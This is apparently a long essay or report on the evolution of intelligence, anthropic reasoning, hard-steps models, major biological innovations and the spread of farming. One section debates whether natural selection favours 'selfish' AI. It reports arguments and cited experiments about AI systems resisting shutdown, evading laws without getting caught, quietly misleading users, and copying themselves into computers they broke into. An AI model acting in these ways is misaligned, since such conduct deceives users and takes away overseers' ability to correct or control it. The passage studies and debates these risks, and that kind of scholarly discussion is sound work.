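Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün as saying that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. This is partly because birds' neurons are more densely packed. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds (which include crows) have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

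Mammals do much of their thinking with the neocortex, an outer sheet of six layers. Birds have clumps of neurons instead, and for much of the twentieth century anatomists took this to mean that bird behaviour was mostly reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections and found that a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge contains circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different places, which suggested that they had evolved separately.

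Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined these approaches. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues injected chick embryos at three stages of development with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, then checked where the marked neurons ended up. The neurons that receive signals from the senses formed first in the chick's ridge, whereas in the mouse neocortex other neurons form before them. The finished chick circuit does a similar job to the mouse's, but it grows from a part of the embryonic brain that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and the area for smell.

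In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) compared individual cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp down the activity of other neurons. Their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have diverged outside the hippocampal area. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. They found that some excitatory neurons in birds resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

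These results favour the view that the circuits evolved separately, from partly shared components. They don't show that intelligence evolved separately, because the experiments used chickens, mice and geckos, which aren't known for reasoning, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied sensory circuits. But if similar circuits evolved twice, the evolution of intelligence probably didn't depend on a single lucky event that produced the neocortex.

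### Why the others did not build technology

The most popular explanation is that other animals lack language and teaching, so little knowledge accumulates from one generation to the next. Octopuses are an extreme case. Most live alone for only a year or two, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so each octopus has to learn on its own. According to Shulman and Bostrom, wild crows do pass on patterns of tool use. But nobody has seen crow tools improve over the generations in anything like the way human tools did.

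Bodies and habitats matter too. Dolphins have no hands, and nobody can light a fire or smelt metal under water. This seems enough to explain why dolphins have no industry, however clever they are. But it is a poor explanation for chimpanzees, which have hands, or for elephants, whose trunks can pick up small objects. Most clever animals can manipulate things well enough to use tools, so their obstacle is probably something else.

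Another possibility is that the drawbacks of more intelligence outweighed its benefits. A human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Shulman and Bostrom add that clever animals tend to mature slowly, and that animals with short, dangerous lives have less time to benefit from learning. Natural selection should increase intelligence only until the drawbacks of a further increase match its benefits. Crows may have been at that point for millions of years. If so, they are not on the way to human-level intelligence, and more time would not get them there unless their circumstances changed.

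Finally, humans may be the only species to have built technology because they did it first and then prevented others from doing so. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions, which may have included all other human-like species, and now firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first technological species usually pre-empts the rest, most such species will find no others on their planet, even where intelligence evolves easily.

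Suppose that, without us, another lineage would produce a technological species about once every 50 million years. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so the chance of a second such species appearing in that time would be about 0.6 per cent. The lack of a rival today is therefore very weak evidence that such species are unlikely to evolve.

Pre-emption cannot explain why no species built technology before us, though. Lori Marino and colleagues found that the relative brain size of dolphins' ancestors increased markedly about 15 million years ago. For most of the time since then, some dolphins had larger brains for their size than any primate, and there were no humans to stop them. Living in water is an obvious handicap for dolphins, but land animals had no humans in their way either. The absence of technology over that long period needs one of the other explanations, and different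 animals probably lacked different things.

### Does our existence show that intelligence is easy to evolve?

Philosophers and AI researchers have used human evolution to argue that machines with human-level intelligence are feasible. Shulman and Bostrom set out the argument roughly as follows.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then it was not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
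3. If it was not extremely hard for a blind process, it should not be extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The third premise depends on the method engineers would use. Copying evolution by brute force looked hopeless in 2012. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that there are about 10²⁵ neurons in the animal world at any one time. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but nobody knew how much. So the argument has to rely on the more general idea that people who can plan should be able to solve a problem that blind search has solved.

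Their main concern was the second premise. They compared a scenario in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one in which it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both scenarios, anyone who asks how often such intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain histories contain anyone to observe them.

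Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts the evolution of intelligence with that of sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet. We could have existed without it, so its presence in bats suggests that it is not that hard to evolve. The same inference fails for intelligence because nobody could be here to notice its absence.

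How badly it fails depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Philosophers have two main proposals.

The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from a group of observers called the reference class. The self-indication assumption is the further claim that, other things being equal, your existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers.

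Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

If you use self-sampling alone and include everyone in the reference class, you start by giving heads a probability of one half. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in a hundred chance if it landed tails. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

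If you add self-indication, you start out thinking tails is a hundred times more likely than heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number then favours heads by a factor of a hundred, so the two factors cancel and you end at fifty-fifty.

The same reasoning applies to planets instead of rooms. If the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, then under self-sampling our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because all such beings find that they evolved, however many there are. Self-indication, by contrast, favors hypotheses with more observers like us. If intelligence evolves 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more often on one hypothesis than on another, the first has about that many times more such observers, which outweighs almost any evidence a biologist could offer.

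Combined with what we observe, self-indication favours a middling difficulty, at which intelligence often evolves but takes billions of years, over the view that evolving it is as easy as possible. If it were very easy, most civilisations would arise early in their planet's life, but ours took 4.5 billion years, and we also see no aliens.

Many people find this too good to be true. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the ordinary evidence made extreme difficulty a trillion trillion times more likely, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars to a cent against it. The same assumption implies that anyone who initially gives a nonzero probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us should become certain that it does. Defenders of self-indication can accept these results. But the argument settles a question in biology with almost no biological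 evidence, which is a reason to be wary of it and to ask what we can learn without it.

### Why crows are better evidence than we are

Under the self-sampling assumption, traits that evolved outside our own ancestry are much more informative about how hard intelligence is to evolve than traits within it. Our existence guarantees that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once in our ancestry, but not that any of it evolved a second time, in crows or octopuses.

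The arithmetic is the same as with the rooms. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with civilisations. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility a hundred times more likely than the first. Learning, memory and tool use in crows are the same kind of evidence. Several lineages have made the step from a worm's nervous system to an animal that makes tools, so that step probably wasn't the great barrier.

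Shulman and Bostrom caution that a crow's brain may work in a way that nobody could scale up to human level, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess and still be useless at everything else. They also note that all these lineages share a planet and a distant ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The worm-like ancestor of humans and octopuses may similarly have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible, and getting it may have taken enormous luck.

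The shared luck could also be more recent. Apes, elephants and crows all evolved after an asteroid wiped out the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If clever animals could flourish on land only after such a disaster, these cases are less independent than their family tree suggests. Octopuses are a useful check because they live in the sea and their lineage had already split off when backbones appeared.

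The largest gap in the evidence from convergence is that no other animal has independently reached human-level reasoning, so convergence is no guide to whether the stretch from crow to human is easy. This leaves Shulman with three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from animals as clever as crows, there may be one very hard step between clever animals and humans, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain. Pre-emption makes it hard to choose between the first two, because in either case we would see no other species at our level.

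The evolutionary argument matters less for judging how hard machine intelligence is to build than it did in 2012, because engineers can now learn this from existing AI systems. It is still one of the few ways to study how often general reasoning arises in nature.

### Counting the hard steps

Another clue is that humans appeared after a time similar to the whole period for which the Earth can support life. The physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed this in 1983, saw no reason why the two should match, since one depends on biology and the other on the Sun. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should probably have appeared earlier. If it usually took about that long, the match would be a coincidence. But if it usually takes far longer, then on the few planets where it evolves at all, it will tend to appear late, as it did on ours. Carter preferred this last explanation and concluded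 that beings like us are very rare.

He suggested that our evolution had depended on a few "hard" steps. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes each as "against the odds within the allowed time". The origin of life might be one such step and the origin of complex cells another.

The number of such steps affects how much time should be left at the end. Suppose *n* hard steps must happen in order within a window of length *T*, and each has the same tiny chance of happening in any year once the previous one is complete. On most planets the sequence never finishes. On the lucky planets where it does, the dates of the steps fall like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, made up of the wait before each step and the time left over after the last. No piece tends to be longer than the others, so the expected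 length of each, including the last, is

*T*/(*n* + 1).

If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and has 1 billion left, then 1 = 5.5/(*n* + 1), which gives *n* = 4.5 and would mean four or five hard steps. Carter originally assumed a window of 10 billion years, with more than half of it still to come, and so concluded that there could be only one or two.

This is a very loose estimate. With *n* hard steps, the chance of having at least 1 billion years left is (4.5/5.5)ⁿ. For ten steps this is about 13 per cent, so ten would be somewhat surprising but quite possible. With a single step, the chance of having no more than 1 billion years left is about 18 per cent. The timing therefore makes dozens of hard steps very unlikely, but it is weak evidence for choosing between one and ten. The formula also assumes that there were some hard steps.

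The timing also can't show how hard each step was. Robin Hanson compared the problem to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, when the locks would normally take from a hundredth of an hour to a hundred hours. If you look only at the successful attempts, the three hardest locks all seem to have taken about the same time, between a quarter and a third of an hour. That would hardly change even if one of them took a million years on average.

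The most useful result for understanding human dominance is Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that at most one hard step, and possibly none, occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Hard steps should be about a billion years apart, so two are very unlikely to have fallen within that period.

### Or was the Earth just not ready?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, think there may have been no hard steps at all. They point out that Carter treated the Earth's environment as constant, although it changed enormously. For about the first half of the Earth's history, the atmosphere had almost no oxygen. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, and the air has reliably had that much for only about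 400 million years. Open fires need about 88 per cent. On this view, we came late because the planet took a long time to become habitable for animals like us.

Mills and colleagues also dispute the usual argument that the steps must have been hard because each happened only once. A step could look unique because earlier examples died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage to succeed may also have taken the available space, or changed the environment so much that no other could follow. Early life, for example, eventually filled the air with oxygen, which would have destroyed the conditions in which life began. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may similarly have "pulled up the ladder" by dominating their niche and driving rival lineages to extinction.

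They do not claim to have refuted Carter, and Hanson's *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025) argues that they leave some evidence unexplained. The great changes in the history of life are spaced roughly evenly, and the gaps between them are similar to the time that remains. The hard-steps model predicts both, and Hanson thinks that without it the match must be a remarkable coincidence. He also asks why we see no sign of other civilisations if nothing on the way to ours was unlikely.

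The spacing seems weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues estimate that the gaps between the five most popular candidates were between 0.5 and 1.4 billion years. If the remaining time could have been anything from 100 million to 5 billion years, with each doubling equally likely, it had about a one in four chance of falling within the range of those gaps. Some researchers also choose their candidates partly because they are well spaced, so the even spacing is less surprising. The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is a better objection, although the obstacle could come after intelligence evolves, in travelling between stars or in surviving long enough to try.

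Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views. He keeps the hard steps but adds periods during which the next step was impossible because the planet was still changing. His best estimate is four steps without these delays, and between two and three if the delays total 1.5 billion years. One of these steps is the emergence of humans, and he suggests that the others were oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells. Astronomers may eventually be able to test this, because Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, while Watson expects that we will almost certainly find none.

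Oxygen explains the last step least well. If the air had enough oxygen for humans 400 million years ago, something else must account for nearly all of the wait since then. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues answer partly by questioning whether humans are so unusual, since most of the abilities behind technology exist in other species to some degree. They also note that an industrial civilisation tens of millions of years ago might have left no evidence we could distinguish from natural processes, but there is no positive reason to believe one existed. It seems more likely that the last step was either improbable or rarely worth taking.

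### Arising is not dominating

Convergent evolution is fairly good evidence that intelligence up to about the level of a crow or an ape arises readily once animals have nervous systems. There is much less evidence that such intelligence makes a species dominant. Chimpanzees number at most about 300,000 in the wild, and New Caledonian crows live on a few Pacific islands. Before humans arrived, no clever lineage had reshaped the land or driven out its less clever competitors on a large scale.

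Intelligence did bring these animals some advantage. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 cases in which people had introduced birds outside their native range. Species with larger brains for their size were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they were better at finding new ways to feed. This supports the claim that general reasoning helps in unfamiliar conditions. But the advantage was an ordinary one, comparable to having a broad diet, and many other species could still live alongside them.

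If dominance increased steadily with intelligence, apes and dolphins should have been at least slightly dominant. They weren't, so dominance probably either rises sharply at some level of intelligence above theirs or depends on combining intelligence with something else, such as hands and a culture that accumulates. We can't tell which from the animal record, but it suggests that a capability can exist for tens of millions of years, in several places at once, and have little effect on the world until the rest of the combination is present.

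Once one species had the whole combination, it mattered little how easily others might have evolved it. Natural selection would have needed millions of years to produce a rival, and humans spread much faster than that. Neither crows nor chimpanzees could copy human technology in the meantime.

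## Biological innovations that spread across the planet, and those that did not

Evolution has produced many innovations besides intelligence, most of them with a much longer record. Four are useful comparisons because biologists know roughly how often each arose, how long it took to matter and how much of the living world now depends on it.

| Innovation | Independent origins | From origin to abundance | Share today |
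|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | One | Unclear, perhaps 600 million years or more | About 99 per cent of the organic matter that living things build from carbon dioxide |
| Social life in ants and termites | Two | Roughly 100 million years | Under 2 per cent of insect species, but about half the mass of soil arthropods |
| C4 photosynthesis in grasses | More than 20, and over 60 in all plants | About 20 to 25 million years | About 3 per cent of plant species, but a fifth to a quarter of plant production on land |
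| Powered flight | Four | No visible delay in insects or bats, tens of millions of years in birds | About two-thirds of named animal species, but under a tenth of animal mass |

Oxygen-producing photosynthesis uses sunlight to split water and build sugars. Older forms of photosynthesis needed ingredients scarcer than water, such as hydrogen sulphide, so the new form worked in almost any wet place with light. Mills and colleagues trace it to the ancestors of cyanobacteria, a group of microbes. Oxygen began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago, and geologists disagree about whether cyanobacteria appeared shortly before that or hundreds of millions of years earlier. Oxygen was poisonous to many existing microbes, whose descendants survive mainly in mud, guts and other places that air doesn't reach.

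Plants acquired this ability from cyanobacteria. More than a billion years ago, a larger cell took in a cyanobacterium and kept it alive, and the green structures inside plant cells descend from it. The ability spread across the planet, but cyanobacteria, which had it first, now account for only about a quarter of production in the oceans, or roughly an eighth of the world's total. Most of the rest comes from algae and plants.

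Ants and termites live in colonies where most members don't breed and instead gather food, nurse the young or fight. Ants descend from wasps and termites from cockroaches, so the two groups evolved this arrangement separately. In 2023 Yuval Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that termites make up about 40 per cent of the dry mass of soil arthropods (insects, mites and their relatives) and ants about 10 per cent. The great majority of insect species are still solitary, though, so colonies reshaped life on the ground without displacing most other insect species.

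In ordinary photosynthesis, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide sometimes captures oxygen instead, which wastes energy. Plants with C4 photosynthesis reduce this waste by pumping carbon dioxide into the cells where the enzyme works, and they also lose less water. The pump uses energy, and the benefits outweigh this in hot, bright places but not in cool or shady ones. C4 grasses therefore dominate tropical savannas and are scarce in northern forests.

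Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight, which gave them access to food and escape routes that walking animals lacked. But even a very useful capability can disappear where its benefits no longer outweigh the energy it requires. The dodo's ancestors and many other island birds lost flight because wings and flight muscles take a lot of energy to grow and maintain.

### Does it matter how often something evolved?

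How many times an innovation evolved is a poor guide to its impact. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved only once, yet it changed the planet far more than C4 photosynthesis, which evolved dozens of times and changed the warmer grasslands. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* uses the term "Black Swan events" for innovations that happened only once and had enormous effects.

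UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* describes a 2006 review by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij of 23 innovations that biologists had thought unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and another 55 that evolved repeatedly. The supposedly unique ones were older on average. According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, Vermeij attributed this to evidence being lost over time, though it could also mean that early evolution depended more on luck. He argued that photosynthesis, and even language, would probably appear again if life started over, though at different times and in somewhat different forms.

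Lost evidence is a better explanation for ancient traits than for language, which is much younger. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* suggests that the first organisms to evolve a trait can keep others from evolving it later, which could explain both cases. The same kind of pre-emption may have kept other species from building technology. Living things evolved two unrelated ways of harvesting light early on, and these may have left no room for a third. This supports the idea of pre-emption, but it did not prevent the ancestors of plants from acquiring photosynthesis by capturing cyanobacteria.

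### Long delays before success

Andreas Wagner, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Zurich, calls innovations that stay marginal for a long time and then flourish "sleeping beauties". His best example in Quanta Magazine's *Andreas Wagner Pursues the Secrets to Evolutionary Success* (2023) is grasses, which spent about 40 million years at the margins before they covered huge areas and diversified into some 10,000 species. Mammals stayed marginal for more than 100 million years. During that time they evolved swimming and airborne forms that died out, and later mammals evolved these ways of life again. In Big Issue, Wagner also describes a family of saltwater clams that existed for 350 million years before diversifying into 500 species.

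The length of the delay depends on what counts as success. *Approaches to Macroevolution* warns that splitting into many species is very different from becoming ecologically dominant. Ants appeared about 140 million years ago and, according to Wagner, began branching into today's species some 40 million years later. But they make up about 1 per cent or less of the insects in amber from the age of dinosaurs, and became common only around 50 million years ago, about 90 million years after they first appeared.

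Innovations that had long stayed rare often spread after the environment changed. In *Nature's Sleeping Beauties*, Stöcklin reports Wagner's view that grasses spread when the climate became drier, because they already used water efficiently. C4 grasses, which evolved around 30 million years ago, expanded mainly between 8 and 3 million years ago, probably helped by fire, seasonal drought and low levels of carbon dioxide. Mammals became dominant only after an asteroid hit the Earth.

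Wagner's laboratory has shown that useful traits can exist before natural selection favours them. His team bred *E. coli* to resist the antibiotic ampicillin, then exposed the bacteria to more than 200 new toxic environments. They coped fairly well in about 20 of these, as a by-product of adapting to ampicillin.

Wagner thinks reading and writing were also by-products, and that the earliest modern humans could have learned both. He is probably right, because people from every living population can learn to read, and some of those populations began to separate 200,000 years ago or more. This makes the long gap between the first *Homo sapiens* and human dominance look less strange, since an ability can exist long before there is anything to use it on.

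However, examples like these are chosen in hindsight. Nobody calls a lineage a sleeping beauty if it stayed marginal and died out, so we can't use Wagner's cases to estimate how often a dormant innovation eventually succeeds. *Approaches to Macroevolution* mentions flamingos and anteaters, which have very unusual bodies but have never diversified into many species.

### When generalists win

Ecologists usually attribute the success of generalists to varying conditions. Suppose a specialist's population doubles in a wet year and falls to 40 per cent of its size in a dry one, while a generalist's grows by 10 per cent in both. The specialist's average growth factor is higher, at 1.2 against 1.1. But growth compounds, so after one wet year and one dry year the specialist has 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times its original population, while the generalist has 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times.

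If wet and dry conditions instead occur in different places, one specialist can stay in the wet places and another in the dry ones, and each outcompetes the generalist there. Change over time therefore tends to favour generalists, while stable differences between places favour specialists.

Specialists and generalists are both common in nature. Most plant-eating insects feed on a single family of plants, which works as long as those plants are around. In the mass extinction 66 million years ago, animals with broad diets were among those more likely to survive. Joanne Clavel and colleagues concluded in 2011 that specialist species are declining worldwide as people disturb their habitats. Generalists, such as cockroaches, don't need to be intelligent.

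The disadvantage of being a generalist also varies. In 2007 Albert Bennett and Richard Lenski reported on 24 populations of *E. coli* that had lived at 20°C for 2,000 generations. Most had become worse at growing at 40°C, but more than a third had not. Adapting to one condition often, but not always, makes an organism worse at another.

Humans escape much of this trade-off because no single person needs every skill. Patrick Roberts and Brian Stewart proposed in 2018 that our species is a "generalist specialist". Some groups specialised in Arctic coasts and others in rainforest or high mountains, using tools and knowledge that other groups didn't need. A general reasoner that can become a specialist is a much more dangerous competitor than a generalist that is mediocre everywhere.

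One general capability can therefore displace many narrow ones without producing a single winner. Hundreds of thousands of plant species photosynthesise using much the same machinery, and they still compete with one another. AI may develop similarly, with one general method behind many specialised systems. Ecology offers little evidence on whether one owner would control them all.

### Has intelligence proved its worth?

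In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz judges evolutionary strategies by how long lineages last, because an extinct species can't achieve anything more. Cyanobacteria have lasted for at least 2.7 billion years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs killed off about 76 per cent of species. Palaeontologists who study the survivors cite small bodies, varied diets and burrowing or aquatic habits, but not intelligence. The large increase in mammals' brain size came afterwards.

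Klotz also argues that general intelligence is inherently dangerous to those that have it, because a species that understands disease well enough to cure it can also design new diseases. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. If other intelligent species would follow the same course, general intelligence could be self-defeating in the long run, and a well-behaved artificial general intelligence would face the same problem.

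The comparison of lifespans is unfair because it sets whole groups of species against a single species. No species of horseshoe crab has lived for 450 million years, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million. It would be fairer to compare horseshoe crabs with a group like the primates, which have existed for at least 55 million years, or the mammals, which have existed for about 200 million. Klotz acknowledges another bias, which is that we notice the ancient lineages that survived and not the many equally unintelligent ones that didn't.

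Humans may not be the first organisms to endanger themselves. In 2005 Robert Kopp, Joseph Kirschvink and colleagues proposed that oxygen from cyanobacteria destroyed the methane that was keeping the Earth warm, freezing almost the whole planet. If they are right, cyanobacteria caused this catastrophe and survived it. Humans, however, can foresee some dangers. Klotz considers this the most compelling objection to his argument, but replies that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction. NASA made some progress towards this in 2022, when it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

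Studies of other animals link larger brains to both lower mortality and greater extinction risk. Daniel Sol and colleagues compared 236 bird species in 2007 and found that those with larger brains for their size had lower adult mortality. This fits their earlier finding that such birds do better when people introduce them to new regions. But in 2016 Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Both results can be true, since an animal may live longer but breed too slowly for its species to recover from losses. Humans now cause most of those losses, so the mammals' extinction risk also partly reflects how badly other clever animals fare against us.

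A more basic objection to Klotz is that persistence is different from dominance. Horseshoe crabs have persisted without dominating, and only four species remain. The large dinosaurs dominated the land for more than 130 million years and then disappeared. Klotz notes that humans are a negligible part of the mass of living things, with bacteria alone containing about 70 billion tonnes of carbon. But people now use or destroy about a quarter of the plant growth on land each year, about as much as all C4 plants produce.

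Klotz gives good reasons to doubt that general intelligence reliably helps its holders survive for long, but those reasons don't show that it fails to make them dominant while they survive. A capability could give its holders control of the planet for a few centuries and then kill them, which would be a disaster but also a clear case of dominance.

### Is competition between AIs a form of natural selection?

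Natural selection might be more directly relevant to AI if it acts on AI systems themselves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection.

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

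AI meets all three. Companies build different models, reuse designs and data from earlier ones, and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks argues that selection will then favour "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. An AI whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one whose rule is "don't break the law", so it will tend to earn more and be copied more. Systems that hold on to power or resist shutdown would have a similar advantage.

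He adds that a trait's spread depends on the number of generations, not the number of years. A trait that gives a 5 per cent advantage in copying and starts out in 1 per cent of systems would take about 94 generations to reach half of them. That is most of a century at one generation a year, but about four days for programs that copy themselves every hour.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions say nothing about which traits will spread. Dogs meet all three conditions, but breeders killed or stopped breeding from aggressive animals, and the result was generally docility. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, makes the point precisely. If *z* is the strength of some trait and *w* is the number of copies that an individual leaves, the average of *z* changes in one generation by

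Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average number of copies and Δ*z* is the change in the trait between original and copy. The first term is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. Suppose *z* is resistance to human control. If customers and developers drop resistant models, the first term is negative and selection reduces the trait. The second term covers changes that designers make from one version to the next.

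Much therefore depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich call AI "domesticated" because people decide which systems to develop and release. They note that AI also differs from wild organisms because engineers borrow ideas across lineages and make large, planned changes. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AI. But AIs would have to "go feral" and reproduce without supervision for blind selection to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous.

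Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He thinks that breeders under competitive pressure have little choice, because anyone who selects for harmlessness at the expense of performance will lose to someone who doesn't. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition made flying safer, because passengers avoided airlines with bad records. The comparison works only for harms that customers can see. A plane crash is public, but an AI that quietly misleads its users may keep them, so selection by people could favour misbehaviour that they don't detect.

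Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people judge complex AI systems mostly by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. A fault that appears once in a million uses has a 99 per cent chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 uses, but would appear about a thousand times in a billion. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding what was happening inside the animals. That is true, but a widely used AI might do much more damage than a dog before anyone notices.

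Their larger disagreement is about how close AI is to going feral. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes and simple digital replicators reliably evolve cheating and parasitism. Their reply to Boudry cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models broke into computers to copy themselves. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports models that reproduce with heritable variation and get better at it under selection. But these models depend on the experimenters' equipment to run and train them, much as a virus depends on its host's cells. A lineage also stops evolving if it learns to copy itself perfectly.

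Boudry thinks today's AI systems have no interest in their own survival because their spread doesn't depend on having one. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which seems wise because feral replicators could be very hard to remove. He notes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that natural selection makes pests and germs hard to wipe out, and that smallpox is still the only human disease people have eradicated. Rana and Singh add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an open ecosystem until they can measure it.

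For now, breeding is the better description of AI development, because people still control selection even where they no longer produce the variation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) observes that AI systems already do a substantial and growing share of the work of designing their successors, while humans still decide which ones receive computing power.

Human control over its breeding would not stop AI from spreading widely. There are at least 700 million dogs in the world and probably fewer than 300,000 wolves, because people feed dogs and take them wherever they go. AI could also spread everywhere and reshape the economy because people find it useful. If anyone ruled through AI in that case, it would be the people who controlled its breeding.

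## Farming and industry

People domesticated dogs first. Crops and livestock followed from about 12,000 years ago and changed the world much more. *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) identifies at least 11 regions where people independently began domesticating plants or animals, including south-west Asia, East Asia, New Guinea and Mesoamerica. In most of these regions, domestication began either 12,000 to 9,000 years ago or 7,000 to 4,000 years ago.

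Farming arose separately in so many places that it probably didn't depend on one lucky invention. People everywhere could probably have farmed long before anyone did, and the warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age may have made it worthwhile. Archaeologists still disagree about how much population pressure and culture contributed.

Farming also began less deliberately than the phrase "agricultural revolution" suggests. Wild cereals drop their seeds when ripe, which makes them hard to harvest. In wheat, barley and rice, plants that keep their seeds attached took 2,000 to 4,000 years to replace the wild kind. Larson and colleagues attribute this change mostly to accident. People who cut stalks with sickles gather more of the seeds that stay attached, and so later sow more of them.

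### How farming crossed Europe

Europe has the most detailed evidence of how farming spread. Farming reached the south-east about 9,000 years ago and nearly all of the mainland by 5,000 years ago, according to *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe*. It advanced about 1 kilometre a year on average. Archaeologists long disagreed about whether farmers moved or foragers learned from their neighbours, and ancient DNA has mostly settled this in favour of movement. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, report that 70 to 100 per cent of ancestry was replaced between 6500 and 4000 BC, as descendants of farmers from western Anatolia spread across Europe.

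LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, estimated how many foragers took up farming. They simulated farmers and foragers moving, mating and dying on a map of Europe, varied the rate at which foragers learned from farmers, and compared the resulting mixtures of ancestry with DNA from 618 Neolithic people. In the simulation that matched best, one farmer in 1,000 at the edge of the advance converted a forager to farming each year, and this learning added only about 0.5 per cent to the speed of the advance. Intermarriage could also explain the mixture if no foragers learned to farm and about one mating in 60 was between a farmer and a forager. Isern, Fort and de Rioja (2017), in *The ancient cline of haplogroup K*, had already concluded from maternal DNA that about 98 per cent of farmers neither taught foragers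 nor had children with them.

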